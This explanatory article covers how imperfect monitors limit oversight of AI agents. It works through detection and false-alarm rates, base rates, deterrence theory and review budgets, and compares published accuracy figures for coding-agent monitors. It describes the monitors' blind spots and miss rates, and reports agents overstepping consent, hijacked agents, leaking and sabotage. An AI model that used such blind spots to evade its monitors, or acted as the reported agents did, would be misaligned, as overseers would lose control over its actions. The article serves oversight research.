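# How imperfect monitor accuracy limits the oversight of AI agents' actions

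## What is an imperfect monitor, and what is it for?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf. It runs commands, edits files, calls other software and uses the results to choose its next step. The person or organisation that delegates the work is the overseer (economists say "principal"). Overseers are responsible for what their agents do but can rarely look at all of it, so they rely on a monitor, which is any person, program or model that examines an action and decides whether to raise an alarm. Monitors miss some actions they should flag and flag some that are harmless. Working out how much an overseer can learn or prevent with such a monitor takes both statistics and economics.

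Having a person read everything an agent does is not a realistic alternative, and a human reviewer is also an imperfect monitor. In a position paper, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and that people who must approve one step after another stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. Usage figures are consistent with this. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Most of those requests probably deserve approval, so the figure alone does not prove inattention. It is more worrying given the company's own experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command and only 13.6% of them refused it.

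### A coding agent and its monitor

Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, is a useful example because the company has described its monitor in some detail. In "auto mode", a second language model takes over approving commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an incident from an internal log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old lines of development in a shared code repository. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those.

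With auto mode on, the monitor checks that command before it runs. The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. A fast first stage only chooses whether to block or allow the command, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it chooses to block, a slower second stage reasons through the same material and makes the final decision. Here it would block the deletion, because it is irreversible and the user may have meant to delete only branches on their own machine. The agent receives the refusal with a reason and tries something else. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode brings in the human.

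This monitor does not check file reads or edits inside the project folder, on the grounds that they do little damage or that the user can review them later. For counting purposes, an observation is one action that the monitor examined, or its verdict on that action.

A violation is an action the overseer would forbid if they understood what it did. The definition depends on the overseer's wishes because the command alone is often not enough to identify a violation. For example, deleting a remote branch is routine if the user named that branch, but a violation if the agent guessed which one to delete. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor correctly identified the deletion or the overwritten history as dangerous, but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to it.

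This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans since 14 August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced its extension to most Claude apps. The company says auto mode "does not eliminate risk" and still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Four outcomes, two rates

An action either is a violation or is not, and the monitor either raises an alarm or stays silent. That leaves four possibilities.

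| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | Catch, probability *t* | Miss, probability 1 − *t* |
| Not a violation | False alarm, probability *f* | Correct pass, probability 1 − *f* |

If the agent tries to delete branches on a guess, it is a catch when the monitor blocks the command and a miss when the command runs. If the user had listed the branches by name and the monitor blocks the deletion, it is a false alarm. The detection rate *t* is the probability of an alarm given that the action is a violation, and the false alarm rate *f* is the probability of an alarm given that it is not. Medicine calls *t* sensitivity and 1 − *f* specificity, and machine learning calls *t* recall. Developers often report the miss rate, 1 − *t*, instead of *t*.

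The base rate is the share of actions that are violations before any monitoring. Neither *t* nor *f* depends on it, because each is a share within one row of the table. A developer can therefore estimate them from separate collections of actions. Anthropic used 52 real cases of the agent overstepping for one and 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff for the other. The base rate matters a great deal when someone must decide whether to believe an alarm, but it depends on the agent and its work, so testing the monitor alone can't reveal it.

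### The threshold and the ROC curve

Many monitors produce something finer than yes or no, namely a score for how suspicious an action looks. The overseer picks a threshold *c*, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score *S* reaches it:

*t*(*c*) = P(*S* ≥ *c* | violation)

*f*(*c*) = P(*S* ≥ *c* | no violation)

Lowering the threshold can only increase the number of alarms, on both violations and harmless actions, so *t* and *f* rise together. Plotting *t* against *f* for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The curve runs from the corner where the monitor never raises an alarm (both rates zero) to the corner where it always does (both 100%). A monitor whose scores are unrelated to violations lies on the straight line between those corners, where *t* = *f*, and does no better than flagging actions at random. A good monitor's curve bends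 towards the corner where *t* is 100% and *f* is zero.

The two stages of auto mode show the tradeoff between false alarms and misses, although the second stage is a different procedure rather than the first with a changed setting. Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of harmless commands but raised misses from 6.6% to 17% of cases where the agent overstepped.

Raising *t* while lowering *f* requires something other than a change of threshold. Beno (2026), who works for a vendor called Agent Approve, gives an example in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*. He used 2,643 synthetic commands to test models that judge a coding agent's commands against written rules. When he added examples and counterexamples to the rules, detection rose on all 23 models available for the comparison, and false alarms fell on 21 of them. The models were separating the two kinds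 of action better, which puts them on a higher curve.

### Two invented monitors

Two made-up monitors illustrate the arithmetic. Monitor A has *t* = 80% and *f* = 1%, so on average it catches 80 of every 100 violations and stops one of every 100 harmless actions. Monitor B has *t* = 50% and *f* = 10%.

B is worse than A at telling violations from harmless actions, and changing its threshold would not fix this. Suppose the scores of violations and of harmless actions both follow bell curves of the same width. A's rates then imply that the centers of the two curves are about 3.2 standard deviations apart, compared with about 1.3 for B. If the overseer raised B's threshold until its false alarm rate matched A's 1%, B would catch only about 15% of violations. Lowering the threshold until B caught 80% of violations would make it raise an alarm on about a third of harmless actions.

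A stricter way to compare the two needs no assumption about bell curves. In the statistician David Blackwell's sense, one source of information dominates another if adding noise to the better one can reproduce the worse one exactly. Liu (2026) applies this to monitoring in *Blackwell Boundaries*, pointing out that an overseer can always degrade a rich log on purpose, but a poor log may not support every policy that the rich one does. A dominates B in this sense. If an overseer keeps a random 60.1% of A's alarms and turns a random 9.5% of its silences into alarms, the detection rate becomes 0.80 × 0.601 + 0.20 × 0.095, or 50%, and the false alarm rate becomes 0.01 × 0.601 + 0.99 × 0.095, or 10%, which are B's rates. So an overseer can do anything with A's verdict on an action that is possible with B's, and no random relabelling of B's verdicts will produce A's. How much this advantage matters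 depends on what the overseer wants the monitor for.

### Detection and deterrence

One use of a monitor is detection. Here the overseer assumes that the agent would behave the same way without the monitor, and tries to learn what that behaviour is. The agent might overstep on one command in a thousand, or never. The overseer wants to know whether a particular command is a violation, or whether the agent commits more violations than it should. Errors do harm by misleading the overseer, who may then miss a command that deletes a branch or spend an hour investigating a harmless one.

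The other use is deterrence, where the agent's behaviour depends on the consequences of an alarm. A violation brings the agent some gain *g*, and an alarm brings it some loss *L*, whether or not the alarm was justified. The overseer decides in advance what follows an alarm, and the monitor helps to the extent that an alarm is more likely when the agent violates than when it complies. An agent can "choose" in this sense without having feelings or a plan, as long as its behaviour varies with consequences, either because the model reasons about them in the moment or because training has already shaped it that way. It is uncertain whether present-day agents behave like this. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, point out that an overseer who wants to change an AI agent's incentives must either understand what "motivates" it or assume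 that it responds as people do.

For a program, the gain might be completing a task that training has rewarded. Liu lists losses an overseer could impose: demands for evidence, confinement to a sandbox, retraining, and withdrawn permissions. In Claude Code the loss is deliberately small. After a false alarm the agent only has to retry once, which Anthropic says is why long tasks can survive false alarms. This suits a monitor meant to stop individual commands, but it is a weak deterrent because a justified alarm also leads to little more than a retry until the agent has been refused many times.

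A monitor can deter violations even when its signal tells the overseer nothing new about what the agent did. *Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979), a founding paper in the economics of incentives, derives a payment rule that lowers the agent's reward when the evidence suggests that it did not take the intended action. A footnote adds that it is not quite accurate to read the rule as a response to what the evidence reveals. Within the model, the overseer knows the payment rule and can work out what a rational agent will do under it, so the overseer learns nothing new from the evidence. The penalty still follows the signal, because the prospect of the penalty produced the good behaviour. For a monitor, this means that if deterrence works completely, there are no violations and every alarm is false. If the overseer correctly infers that the agent complied and therefore waives the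 penalty, it removes the agent's reason to comply.

### Hidden action

Economists use the terms hidden action and moral hazard for settings in which an overseer gets only noisy signals of what an agent chose to do. In *The Economics of Agency*, Arrow (1984) says hidden action arises when the overseer cannot observe the agent's action directly and the action influences the outcome without fully determining it. If the action fully determined the outcome, the overseer could infer the action from the outcome. A patient cannot tell how diligent the doctor was, because careful treatment sometimes fails and careless treatment sometimes succeeds. Similarly, a landlord who sees a poor harvest does not know whether to blame the tenant or the weather.

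The older name comes from insurance. Fire insurance makes owners less careful and gives a few of them a reason to commit arson. The Nobel Prize organisation's popular account of that year's economics award (Nobel Prize, 2016) traces this problem to a conflict of interests combined with a failure to measure how careful people are. Full insurance would do no harm if everyone were equally careful with or without it. If the insurer could see every careless act, it could pay for all true accidents and refuse to pay for recklessness.

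A coding agent supplies both ingredients, though its actions are "hidden" only in a limited sense. The monitor can read the text of every command but may lack the information needed to judge whether the command is appropriate. One agent in Anthropic's log, told "cancel my job", looked up the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name. The monitor receives the deletion command but not the result of the search. Arrow would call this hidden information, a related category in which the agent has observed something that the overseer has not. The distinction matters much less to an overseer who learns only whether the monitor raised an alarm, because that overseer has only a noisy signal in either case.

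Holmstrom noted that observing actions fully is generally impossible or prohibitively costly, and asked whether partial observation is useful. In his model, any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can leave both parties better off. So even a monitor like B may be worth having, though the theorem doesn't establish how much it is worth.

### Fixed behaviour and fixed accuracy

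Calculations about monitors use one or both of two assumptions. Fixed behaviour means that the agent's actions do not depend on the monitor. Fixed accuracy means that *t* and *f* stay the same whatever the agent does, so a violation sets off monitor A with probability 80% whether the agent committed it by accident or tried hard to make it look innocent.

Medical screening can usually assume both fixed behaviour and fixed accuracy, since a tumour does not change its shape because a scan is due. Principal-agent models study the agent's choices, so they drop the assumption of fixed behaviour, but they usually keep fixed accuracy. In Holmstrom's model, the agent picks the action but cannot change the probabilities that link each action to each signal. Liu applies the same structure to AI agents. Honest work and two kinds of deviation each generate logs, test results and monitor verdicts with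 set probabilities, and the overseer then keeps or restricts the agent's access. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, models a personal assistant program whose effort is hidden and responds to rewards. He explicitly treats verification as exogenous, meaning that the model takes its strength as given, and leaves a full treatment of an agent that adapts to verification for future work.

A model with fixed monitor accuracy can still describe an agent that picks the stealthiest way to commit a violation, if each way counts as a separate action with its own probability of an alarm. Liu's two kinds of deviation are a small step toward this. With separate probabilities, however, there is no single *t*. The overseer needs the detection rate for the violation the agent would actually pick, and the developer's test set may not include any similar violations.

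In Claude Code, the agent's behaviour already varies slightly with the monitor's decisions. When the monitor blocks a command, the agent is told to look for a safer path and not to work around the block, so its next command depends on what the monitor just did. The designers evidently also worried that the monitor's accuracy might not stay fixed. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from the monitor so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

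## What does a single alarm tell the overseer?

Suppose for now that the agent's behaviour and the monitor's accuracy stay fixed, so that *t* and *f* are constants. When an alarm goes off, the overseer wants to know how likely it is that a violation really occurred. The detection rate is the probability of an alarm given a violation, so working out the probability of a violation given an alarm also requires the base rate, *p*.

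A share *pt* of all actions are violations that set off the monitor, and a share (1 − *p*)*f* are harmless actions that set it off. So the chance that an alarm is real is

P(violation | alarm) = *pt* / [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

This is Bayes' rule. Machine learning calls the result precision.

If an overseer's agents perform 100,000 actions a day and one in 10,000 is a violation, there are 10 violations and 99,990 harmless actions each day. Monitor A, which flags 80% of violations (*t*) and 1% of harmless actions (*f*), catches 8 of the 10 violations and raises about 1,000 false alarms, so under 1% of its alarms are real. Monitor B (*t* = 50%, *f* = 10%) catches 5 and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so about one in 2,000 of its alarms is real.

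These alarms still carry information, which is easier to see with odds:

odds of a violation after an alarm = (*t*/*f*) × odds before it

The ratio *t*/*f* is 80 for A and 5 for B. An alarm from A therefore raises the odds of a violation from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 125, so a violation is still very unlikely. Silence from A divides the odds by about five. A silent monitor is reassuring mostly because almost every action was harmless to begin with.

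For half of the alarms to be real, *t*/*f* must equal the odds against a violation, here 9,999 to 1. With *t* at 80%, *f* has to fall to about 0.008%, or eight false alarms a day. Raising *t* barely helps, because even a monitor that caught every violation would need an *f* of about 0.01%.

### Axelsson's argument and its reception

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) was the first full statement of this limit in computer security. Intrusion detection systems monitor a computer network for break-ins. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, which would log about a million records a day and suffer perhaps two attempted break-ins, each leaving traces in ten records. Grouping the records in tens gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of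 1 in 100,000 for 66% of its alarms to be real. At the same false alarm rate but a more realistic detection rate of 70%, 58% of alarms would be real. At a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, the site would get about 100 false alarms a day. Somebody could conceivably check that many, but only about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson thought the staff would have stopped caring about them. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits a detector's performance more than the ability to recognise intrusions.

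The arithmetic is sound, but the requirement that about half the alarms be real is a judgement. Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms security staff will tolerate, so he relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills, which suggested that even 50% false alarms would be too many. He also assumed the number of break-ins. He compared published test results with his requirement and found that several detectors had false alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, while a few came close. He added that nobody had proved that detectors couldn't meet the requirement.

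Two decades later, Erbacher's *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem persisted and that the field was still unclear about what counts as a low false alarm rate. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) treats later research on floods of alerts as a response to Axelsson. It cites Yang and colleagues, who found that a real security operations centre received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day and that 0.01% of them were true attacks. That is about 2 to 13 attacks a day, not far from Axelsson's guess.

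Many of the other alerts correctly matched the activity the detection rule was written to find, but that activity had a legitimate business reason. This happened in 49% of cases. A coding agent's monitor raises the same kind of false alarm when it flags a destructive command that the user requested. Getting better at recognising destructive commands won't remove such alarms.

### Why test results look better

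Test sets for monitors usually contain a far higher share of violations than real work does, which makes alarms look more trustworthy than they are. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives an extreme example. The agent failed in 144 of its 165 pooled test runs, and 97% to 99% of the detector's flags were correct. The threshold allowed the detector to flag 10% of successful runs. If only one run in a hundred failed, about 9% of flags would be correct at that threshold, even if the detector caught every failure. The paper warns that most flags would be false at realistic failure rates. One remedy is to use the formula above to restate precision at a chosen base rate. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests monitors that try to predict harmful behaviour, does this.

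*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows how much difference this makes. A hijacked agent is one that has started following an attacker's instructions. One detector scored 0.879 on a common ranking measure, meaning it ranked a random attacked run above a random unattacked one about 88% of the time. Yet when its threshold was meant to catch 80% of attacks and attacks made up 2% of runs, it raised about 12 false alerts for every true one. If attacks made up 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be real. The detector also flagged difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so *f* depends on which harmless actions the developer chose to test.

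An alarm from a human reviewer can also be weak evidence of sabotage. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), auditors read records of research work and estimated the probability of sabotage. If an estimate of 50% or more counts as an alarm, they flagged 30 of 55 sabotaged assignments and 17 of 49 honest ones. If 1% of assignments were sabotaged, only 1.6% of such flags would be right, barely better than the 1% expected from picking assignments at random. The paper cautions that this calculation holds *t* and *f* fixed, but auditors who expected sabotage to be rare might judge differently.

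### When an alarm is worth acting on

Acting on alarms can make sense even when nearly all of them are false. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a system for spotting malicious commands that produced far more false alarms than its developers expected. They still argued that having analysts sift through the extra alarms was better than risking a missed attack. Whether they were right depends on how much harm a missed attack would do and how much of the analysts' time the false alarms take up.

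Let *M* be the cost of a miss, meaning the harm that acting on the alarm would have prevented, and let *W* be the cost of acting on a harmless action. Acting pays on average when

P(violation | alarm) × *M* > P(no violation | alarm) × *W*

Dividing both sides by *M* and by the probability of no violation puts the odds after the alarm on the left. Replacing those odds with (*t*/*f*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) and rearranging gives

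*t*/*f* > [(1 − *p*)/*p*] × (*W*/*M*)

So *t*/*f* must exceed the odds against a violation, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm and divided by the harm of a miss. At a base rate of one in 10,000, A's alarms are worth acting on only if a miss is more than about 125 times as harmful as a false alarm. For B, a miss must be about 2,000 times as harmful. If checking a false alarm takes five minutes of an engineer's time, the harm of a miss must be equivalent to more than about ten hours of that time with A, and about 167 hours, or a month of full-time work, with B.

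Below that point the overseer does best to ignore every alarm and act as they would without a monitor, so the monitor has no value. It is also redundant above an upper limit, where misses do so much harm that the overseer should check even the actions the monitor passed.

| One violation in 10,000 actions | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 126 | 1 in 2,000 |
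| Act on alarms if a miss costs more than | 125 false alarms | 2,000 false alarms |
| Act even without an alarm if a miss costs more than | about 49,500 false alarms | about 18,000 false alarms |

Both costs depend on what the overseer does with an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it makes a coding agent retry a command, but more if it wakes an engineer, so the same monitor can be worth using to trigger retries but not to wake engineers. If a person doesn't review the alarm until the next morning, *M* includes only the damage they can still stop or undo then.

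Anthropic's published rates for its auto mode, 17% misses and 0.4% false alarms, give a *t*/*f* of about 207. If one command in 10,000 were a violation, blocking on an alarm would be worthwhile once a miss did about 48 times as much harm as a false alarm. That condition seems easy to meet when a false alarm only leads to a retry.

### A little information can be worth nothing

Suppose a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, and measure harm in units of one false alarm. Acting on A's alarms prevents 8,000 units of harm a day and causes about 1,000. Acting on B's prevents 5,000 and causes 10,000, so the overseer ignores B. Now suppose a monitor starts out flagging 1% of actions at random, and its developer gradually raises its detection rate *t* while *f* stays at 1%. The improvement has no value until *t* reaches 10%. After that, each further percentage point prevents another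 100 units of harm a day.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a more general result in 1984, which Chade and Schlee (2001) restate in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*. Let θ measure the amount of information, with θ = 0 meaning none, and let *V*(θ) be the best average outcome the decision-maker can achieve with that information. Under certain conditions, the slope of *V* at θ = 0 is zero, so the marginal value of information is zero when the decision-maker has none.

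With no information, the decision-maker takes the same action whatever signal arrives. A tiny amount of information slightly changes the probability of each signal, but this alone has no effect because every signal still leads to that action. The decision-maker can also adjust the action slightly in response, but the original action was already the best one given the old beliefs, so the gain is even smaller than the adjustment. If the information is useful at all, its value must therefore rise at an increasing rate somewhere. Chade and Schlee note that buyers in this position will not buy small quantities of information. This gives an overseer reason to be suspicious of cheap, slight improvements to a poor monitor.

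*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) gives a simpler explanation for cases with only a few possible actions. Each action is best over a range of beliefs, and information that leaves the decision-maker inside the same range has no value. B's alarm raises the overseer's probability estimate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, and at a cost ratio of 1,000, "ignore it" is the right response at both probabilities.

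The theorem requires the decision-maker's best response to change smoothly as information increases from zero. Chade and Schlee give an exception in which a signal can occur in only one state of the world, so even a rare signal is conclusive. This exception matters a lot for monitors. If a monitor caught only 1% of violations but never raised a false alarm, each alarm would be conclusive, and the monitor would be useful despite its low detection rate. The theorem can also fail when the overseer is already undecided between acting and not acting, because slight evidence is then enough to determine the choice.

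Economists disagree about how general the result is, partly because the answer depends on how one measures information. Whitmeyer measures it by how far it moves beliefs on average and assumes that the decision-maker gets the most useful kind. The first small amount then always has positive marginal value, but it almost always has none if the decision-maker gets the least useful kind. Chade and Schlee concede that their conditions for the theorem are strong, but think that increasing returns are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (De Lara and Gilotte, 2007) gives a condition for zero marginal value that depends only on the information, not on the decision-maker's preferences.

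This is consistent with Holmstrom's finding that any extra information about an agent's action can be useful. In his model the overseer can adjust a payment by any small amount, whereas B's alarm informs a yes-or-no decision. An overseer might also make B useful by pooling many of its verdicts or, if B produces a score, by setting a stricter threshold.

### Limited reviews

In practice an overseer may have a fixed number of people and no good estimate of *M* or *W*. Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, compare the reviewers of agents' actions with security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day and 71% of whom report burnout. They add that judging an agent's decision often takes expertise in the agent's work, so an organisation can't simply hire more people to triage alerts.

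Suppose the reviewers can handle *K* alarms a day out of *N* actions. The overseer then sets the threshold so that

*N* × [*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*] = *K*

Nearly all actions are harmless, so the review budget fixes the false alarm rate *f* at roughly *K*/*N*, and the ROC curve then determines the detection rate. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends choosing the threshold this way. The overseer can do this using only scores from harmless activity, without knowing how common violations are.

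With 100,000 actions a day and the bell-curve assumption from before, the two monitors perform as follows.

| Reviews per day | A: detection rate | A: violations found per day | B: detection rate | B: violations found per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 80% | 8.0 | 15% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 52% | 5.2 | 3.5% | 0.35 |
| 10 | 26% | 2.6 | 0.7% | 0.07 |

Reviewing 100 random actions a day would find one violation every 100 days, so even B is a large improvement if the reviewers are there anyway. But B's detection rate falls sharply as the review budget shrinks, while A's falls more slowly. If the agents take ten times as many actions and the team still reviews only 100 a day, A moves to the bottom row of the table, with a detection rate of 26%. There are then 100 violations a day, and A misses 74 of them, up from about 5 a day before the increase.

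These figures are optimistic if the scores don't follow bell curves at the extremes, where a developer has the fewest examples to test. Some monitors cannot reach a very low false alarm rate at any usable threshold. If a monitor gives its highest possible score to 1% of harmless actions, for instance, a developer can get its false alarm rate down to 0.1% only by setting the threshold so high that the monitor never raises an alarm.

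The overseer also has to decide whether to budget false alarms per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tested a detector for the moment when an agent gives in to an attempt to recruit it and leaks information. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5% per call, 59% of episodes contained at least one flag. An overseer who sends each flagged call to a reviewer can plan around the 5% rate, but one who stops the agent at any flag would interrupt 59% of episodes, and so needs a much stricter threshold.

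Many organisations run a light check first and a more intensive one only on what the first flags. According to Srikumar and Nguyen, Anthropic used this approach to cut the computing overhead of one set of safety classifiers from 23% to about 1%. But the intensive check can't catch anything the light one passed. Later filters lose violations too. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag simulated attacks but not how many of those flags survive later filtering and reach a person. If monitor A catches 80% of violations and a later filter keeps 70% of those, reviewers see 56% of all violations, assuming they look at everything they receive.

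### A guarantee when errors are bounded

Another way to cope with imperfect monitors is to let their scores influence which action goes ahead, without separate alarms. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, work out how much error such a scheme can tolerate. The agent proposes several actions, including a safe default such as deferring to a person, and several monitors score each action. The penalty on an action is the sum, over all monitors, of the absolute difference between its score and the default's score. The system picks the action with the highest usefulness minus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ means more caution.

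Suppose that monitor *i*'s score is never more than σ*ᵢ* away from an ideal score, and let σ be the sum of these limits. The actual penalty then differs from the ideal penalty by at most 2σ, because each monitor scores both the action and the default and can be wrong about each by σ*ᵢ*. If the ideal penalty on every harmful action is at least κ, the actual penalty is at least κ − 2σ. When κ is greater than 2σ, setting λ to *D*/(κ − 2σ) is enough to rule out every harmful action, where *D* is the largest advantage in usefulness that any action has over the default.

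For example, ten monitors that are each off by at most 0.05 can shift the penalty by up to 1. If κ is 3, the guaranteed penalty falls to 2 and the sufficient λ rises by half. If κ is 1 or less, the result gives no guarantee. A higher λ also holds back useful, harmless actions along with the harmful ones.

The bound on error has to hold for every action, which is a much stronger requirement than low average error. Monitor A misses 20% of violations. If it scores those the same as the safe default, they carry no penalty, so no value of λ will stop them. The result also assumes that a harmless default always exists.

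Overman and Bayati don't assume that anyone knows the right λ in advance. Their system raises it after harm and lowers it otherwise. In a test on 300 software problems, the most thorough of three proposed fixes contained a deliberate vulnerability about half the time. With a target of 5%, the system chose a vulnerable fix in 5.0% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the safe default solved 12.0%, and ignoring the monitors solved 29.0% but chose a vulnerable fix in 55.0% of cases. Meeting the target therefore meant giving up most of the agent's usefulness. The system also learned after every choice whether the fix was vulnerable, which an overseer with an imperfect monitor usually doesn't know. Overman and Bayati extend the guarantee to noisy and delayed reports of harm, but they say the method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes, where waiting for harm before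 becoming more cautious does little good.

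## How accurate are the monitors now used on AI agents?

Most published error rates for monitors come from tests on coding agents, often run by the company that built the monitor. The rates vary widely. The same monitor can catch 94% of violations in one test and 19% in another, so each figure should be reported with its task and sample.

### Language models that read the agent's actions

Anthropic's auto mode has the largest set of published results. The 17% miss rate quoted earlier, from 52 real cases in which Claude Code overstepped, is the highest that Anthropic reports. Auto mode's monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, such as pushing code to an untrusted server. Anthropic also ran the monitor on the dangerous commands that the 1,053 paid testers saw in the experiment, and it blocked 89% of them. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic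 attacks into records of real coding sessions. The monitor missed 12% of these at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

OpenAI has a similar monitor for its coding agent, Codex. The agent works inside a sandbox and must ask before it runs anything outside. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second model that answers these requests in place of the user. It refused 90.3% of synthetic cases of overstepping and approved 99.1% of real requests that OpenAI staff had approved. Its false alarm rate is therefore at most about 0.9%, since staff may have been wrong to approve some of the requests it refused. The post gives no sample sizes. In its illustration of typical use, 720 of every 10,000 actions leave the sandbox and the monitor refuses seven of them. That is about 1% of the actions it reviews but 0.07%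 of all actions, so two developers with equally good monitors could report very different refusal rates depending on which total they use.

An independent test of auto mode gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used tasks that deliberately left unclear what the user had authorised. The counts here come from a summary of the work, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The 128 scenarios covered four maintenance jobs, such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service, and varied in how specific the request was and how much damage a mistake could do. The agent took 253 actions, and another Claude model, with some human checking, labelled 142 of them as violations. Auto mode stopped 27 of the 142 violations (19%) and 22 of the 111 harmless actions (19.8%). Because *t* and *f* were nearly equal, an alarm gave the overseer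 almost no evidence that an action was a violation.

| Monitor and test | Violations in the test | *t* | *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, synthetic data leaks (Anthropic) | 1,000 | 94.3% | – |
| Auto mode, synthetic attacks, after strengthening (Anthropic) | not given | 93% | – |
| Auto mode, planted dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 1,053 | 89% | – |
| Auto mode, real overstepping (Anthropic) | 52 | 83% | 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions |
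| Auto mode, unclear permission (Ji and colleagues) | 142 | 19% | 19.8% of 111 harmless actions |
| Codex Auto-review, synthetic overstepping (Trębacz and colleagues) | not given | 90.3% | at most 0.9% |

These monitors give a verdict rather than a score, so the threshold is whatever the wording of their instructions makes it.

The poor result in the independent test is partly due to violations that the monitor never checked. Auto mode lets some actions through by rule, including file edits inside the project folder, so only 160 of the 253 actions reached the monitor. The rates that besthub.dev gives for those 160 imply that they included 91 violations, so another 51 went through unchecked. The monitor also did badly on the actions it checked, catching about 30% of violations and stopping 32% of harmless actions.

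The top and bottom of the table seem to differ mainly in how much depends on the user's consent. Leaking a password is a violation almost regardless of what the user said, while deleting a branch is a violation only if the user didn't want that branch deleted. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misreading consent. The labels are most open to argument in the tests with unclear permission, and a wrong label counts against the monitor even when its verdict was reasonable. Still, an overseer whose agents mostly go wrong by guessing what the user wanted should expect a detection rate below the 83% measured on real overstepping, possibly far below.

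Anthropic also has some evidence from real sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Supervisors scored by the damage they prevent

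Catching a violation is useful only if the overseer can still act on it. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) therefore scored language-model supervisors by what their interventions changed. The agents worked in the simulated back office of an online shop, where they issued refunds, cancelled orders and corrected stock records. The tasks contained traps, and all of the failures were honest mistakes. For example, an agent working out compensation for a late delivery might find an outdated policy first, or overlook a memo that changed the promised dates during a strike.

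Each supervisor followed a recorded run step by step. Before every irreversible action, it could either let the action go ahead or replace it with one of its own. It could intervene only once per run, and it did not know whether the run would fail. After an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its exact state at that moment, carried out the replacement and let the same agent finish the job. They did this five times with the replacement and five times with the agent's original action, and measured the intervention's effect as the difference between the two success rates. They also deducted 5 points from the supervisor for each intervention.

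Five supervisors watched 87 runs, of which 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success.

| Supervisor | Intervened on failing runs | Intervened on good runs | Rise in success rate on failing runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59 of 62 | 2 of 25 | 45.5 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 43.5 points |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 25 | 35.5 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 62 of 62 | 8 of 25 | 32.9 points |
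| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62 of 62 | 3 of 25 | 30.6 points |

If every intervention counts as an alarm, the detection rate is between 95% and 100% per run and the false alarm rate is between 4% and 32%. Yet the interventions raised the success rate by only 31 to 46 percentage points. One reason is that each run had an average of 17 chances to intervene, and an intervention at any of them counts as a detection, even if the agent had not yet made its mistake.

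GPT-6.1 Sol tended to step in too early. On failing runs, its interventions came 31% of the way through on average, and 81% of them made the agent read something, such as an order or a policy document. The agent could still make the same mistake later. When Canale and Soulis showed the model the whole run and told it that the run had failed, its correction raised the success rate by 45.2 points instead of 30.6. The other three supervisors tested both ways showed no clear gap, so this weakness may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. Still, developers can't assume that a model good at explaining failures will be good at preventing them.

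False alarms did almost no harm here. Interventions on good runs changed the success rate by no more than a point, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. Apart from the 5-point penalty, *W*, the loss from acting on a harmless action, was close to zero. This is why even GPT-6 Luna, with eight false alarms, did much better than no supervisor.

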